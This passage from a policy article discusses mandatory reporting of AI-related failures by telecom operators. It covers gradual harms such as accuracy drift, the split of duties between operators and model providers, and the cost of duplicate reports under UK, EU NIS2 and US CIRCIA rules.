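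The proposed scheme would require operators to report high-risk AI failures in a standard format to an existing government body, which would collect and manage the reports. It would build on telecom law and wouldn't need a new AI act or regulator. India's telecom cybersecurity rules already require a first report within six hours and more detail within 24 hours, so operators have people and procedures for reporting.

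The hard part is deciding when gradual harm becomes an incident. An outage has a start time, but a fall in a model's accuracy from 90% to 85% over six months doesn't, so a six-hour reporting deadline makes no sense for it. An operator also can't report a bias that it has never measured. For problems like these, a yearly test with published results would probably reveal more than a duty to report incidents. Incident reporting is better suited to failures like the bad update, which has a clear beginning and a measurable effect.

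It also places the duty on the operator. That makes sense for a model the operator trained itself, but with a hosted model the provider holds the most important facts. The scheme would work better if the standard format had a section for the provider to complete, covering the model version, recent changes and any similar complaints.

### The cost of reporting twice

More reporting takes up the time of the engineers and lawyers who are dealing with the outage. Suppose a UK operator's phone network and data centre fail together. Under the new rules, it would have to report the phone outage to Ofcom, send two reports about the data centre and perhaps tell the Information Commission about any exposed personal data. If it also had customers in the EU, it might owe three more reports under NIS2. If each report took two working days, all seven would take 14 working days, much of it in the first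 week.

In February, the MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether a hospital would have to report an incident at its managed service provider if the provider also had to report it, according to Parallel Parliament. The regulator needs both reports to understand what happened, because the two organisations know different things. In the worked example, the operator knows that 300,000 people lost service, and the provider knows what it changed the night before. Reporting is wasteful when one company has to give several authorities the same information in different formats.

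The EU's proposed single entry point addresses that kind of waste. CIRCIA similarly exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it has given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Neither measure would link an operator's report to its provider's. A shared reference number could do this with little effort if the operator passed it to the provider and both put it on their forms.

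A few questions about AI would add very little work to a report that an operator already has to write. An operator that keeps proper logs can fill in the model's name, version and permissions in minutes, and if an operator can't, the regulator learns that it doesn't know which model was changing its network.
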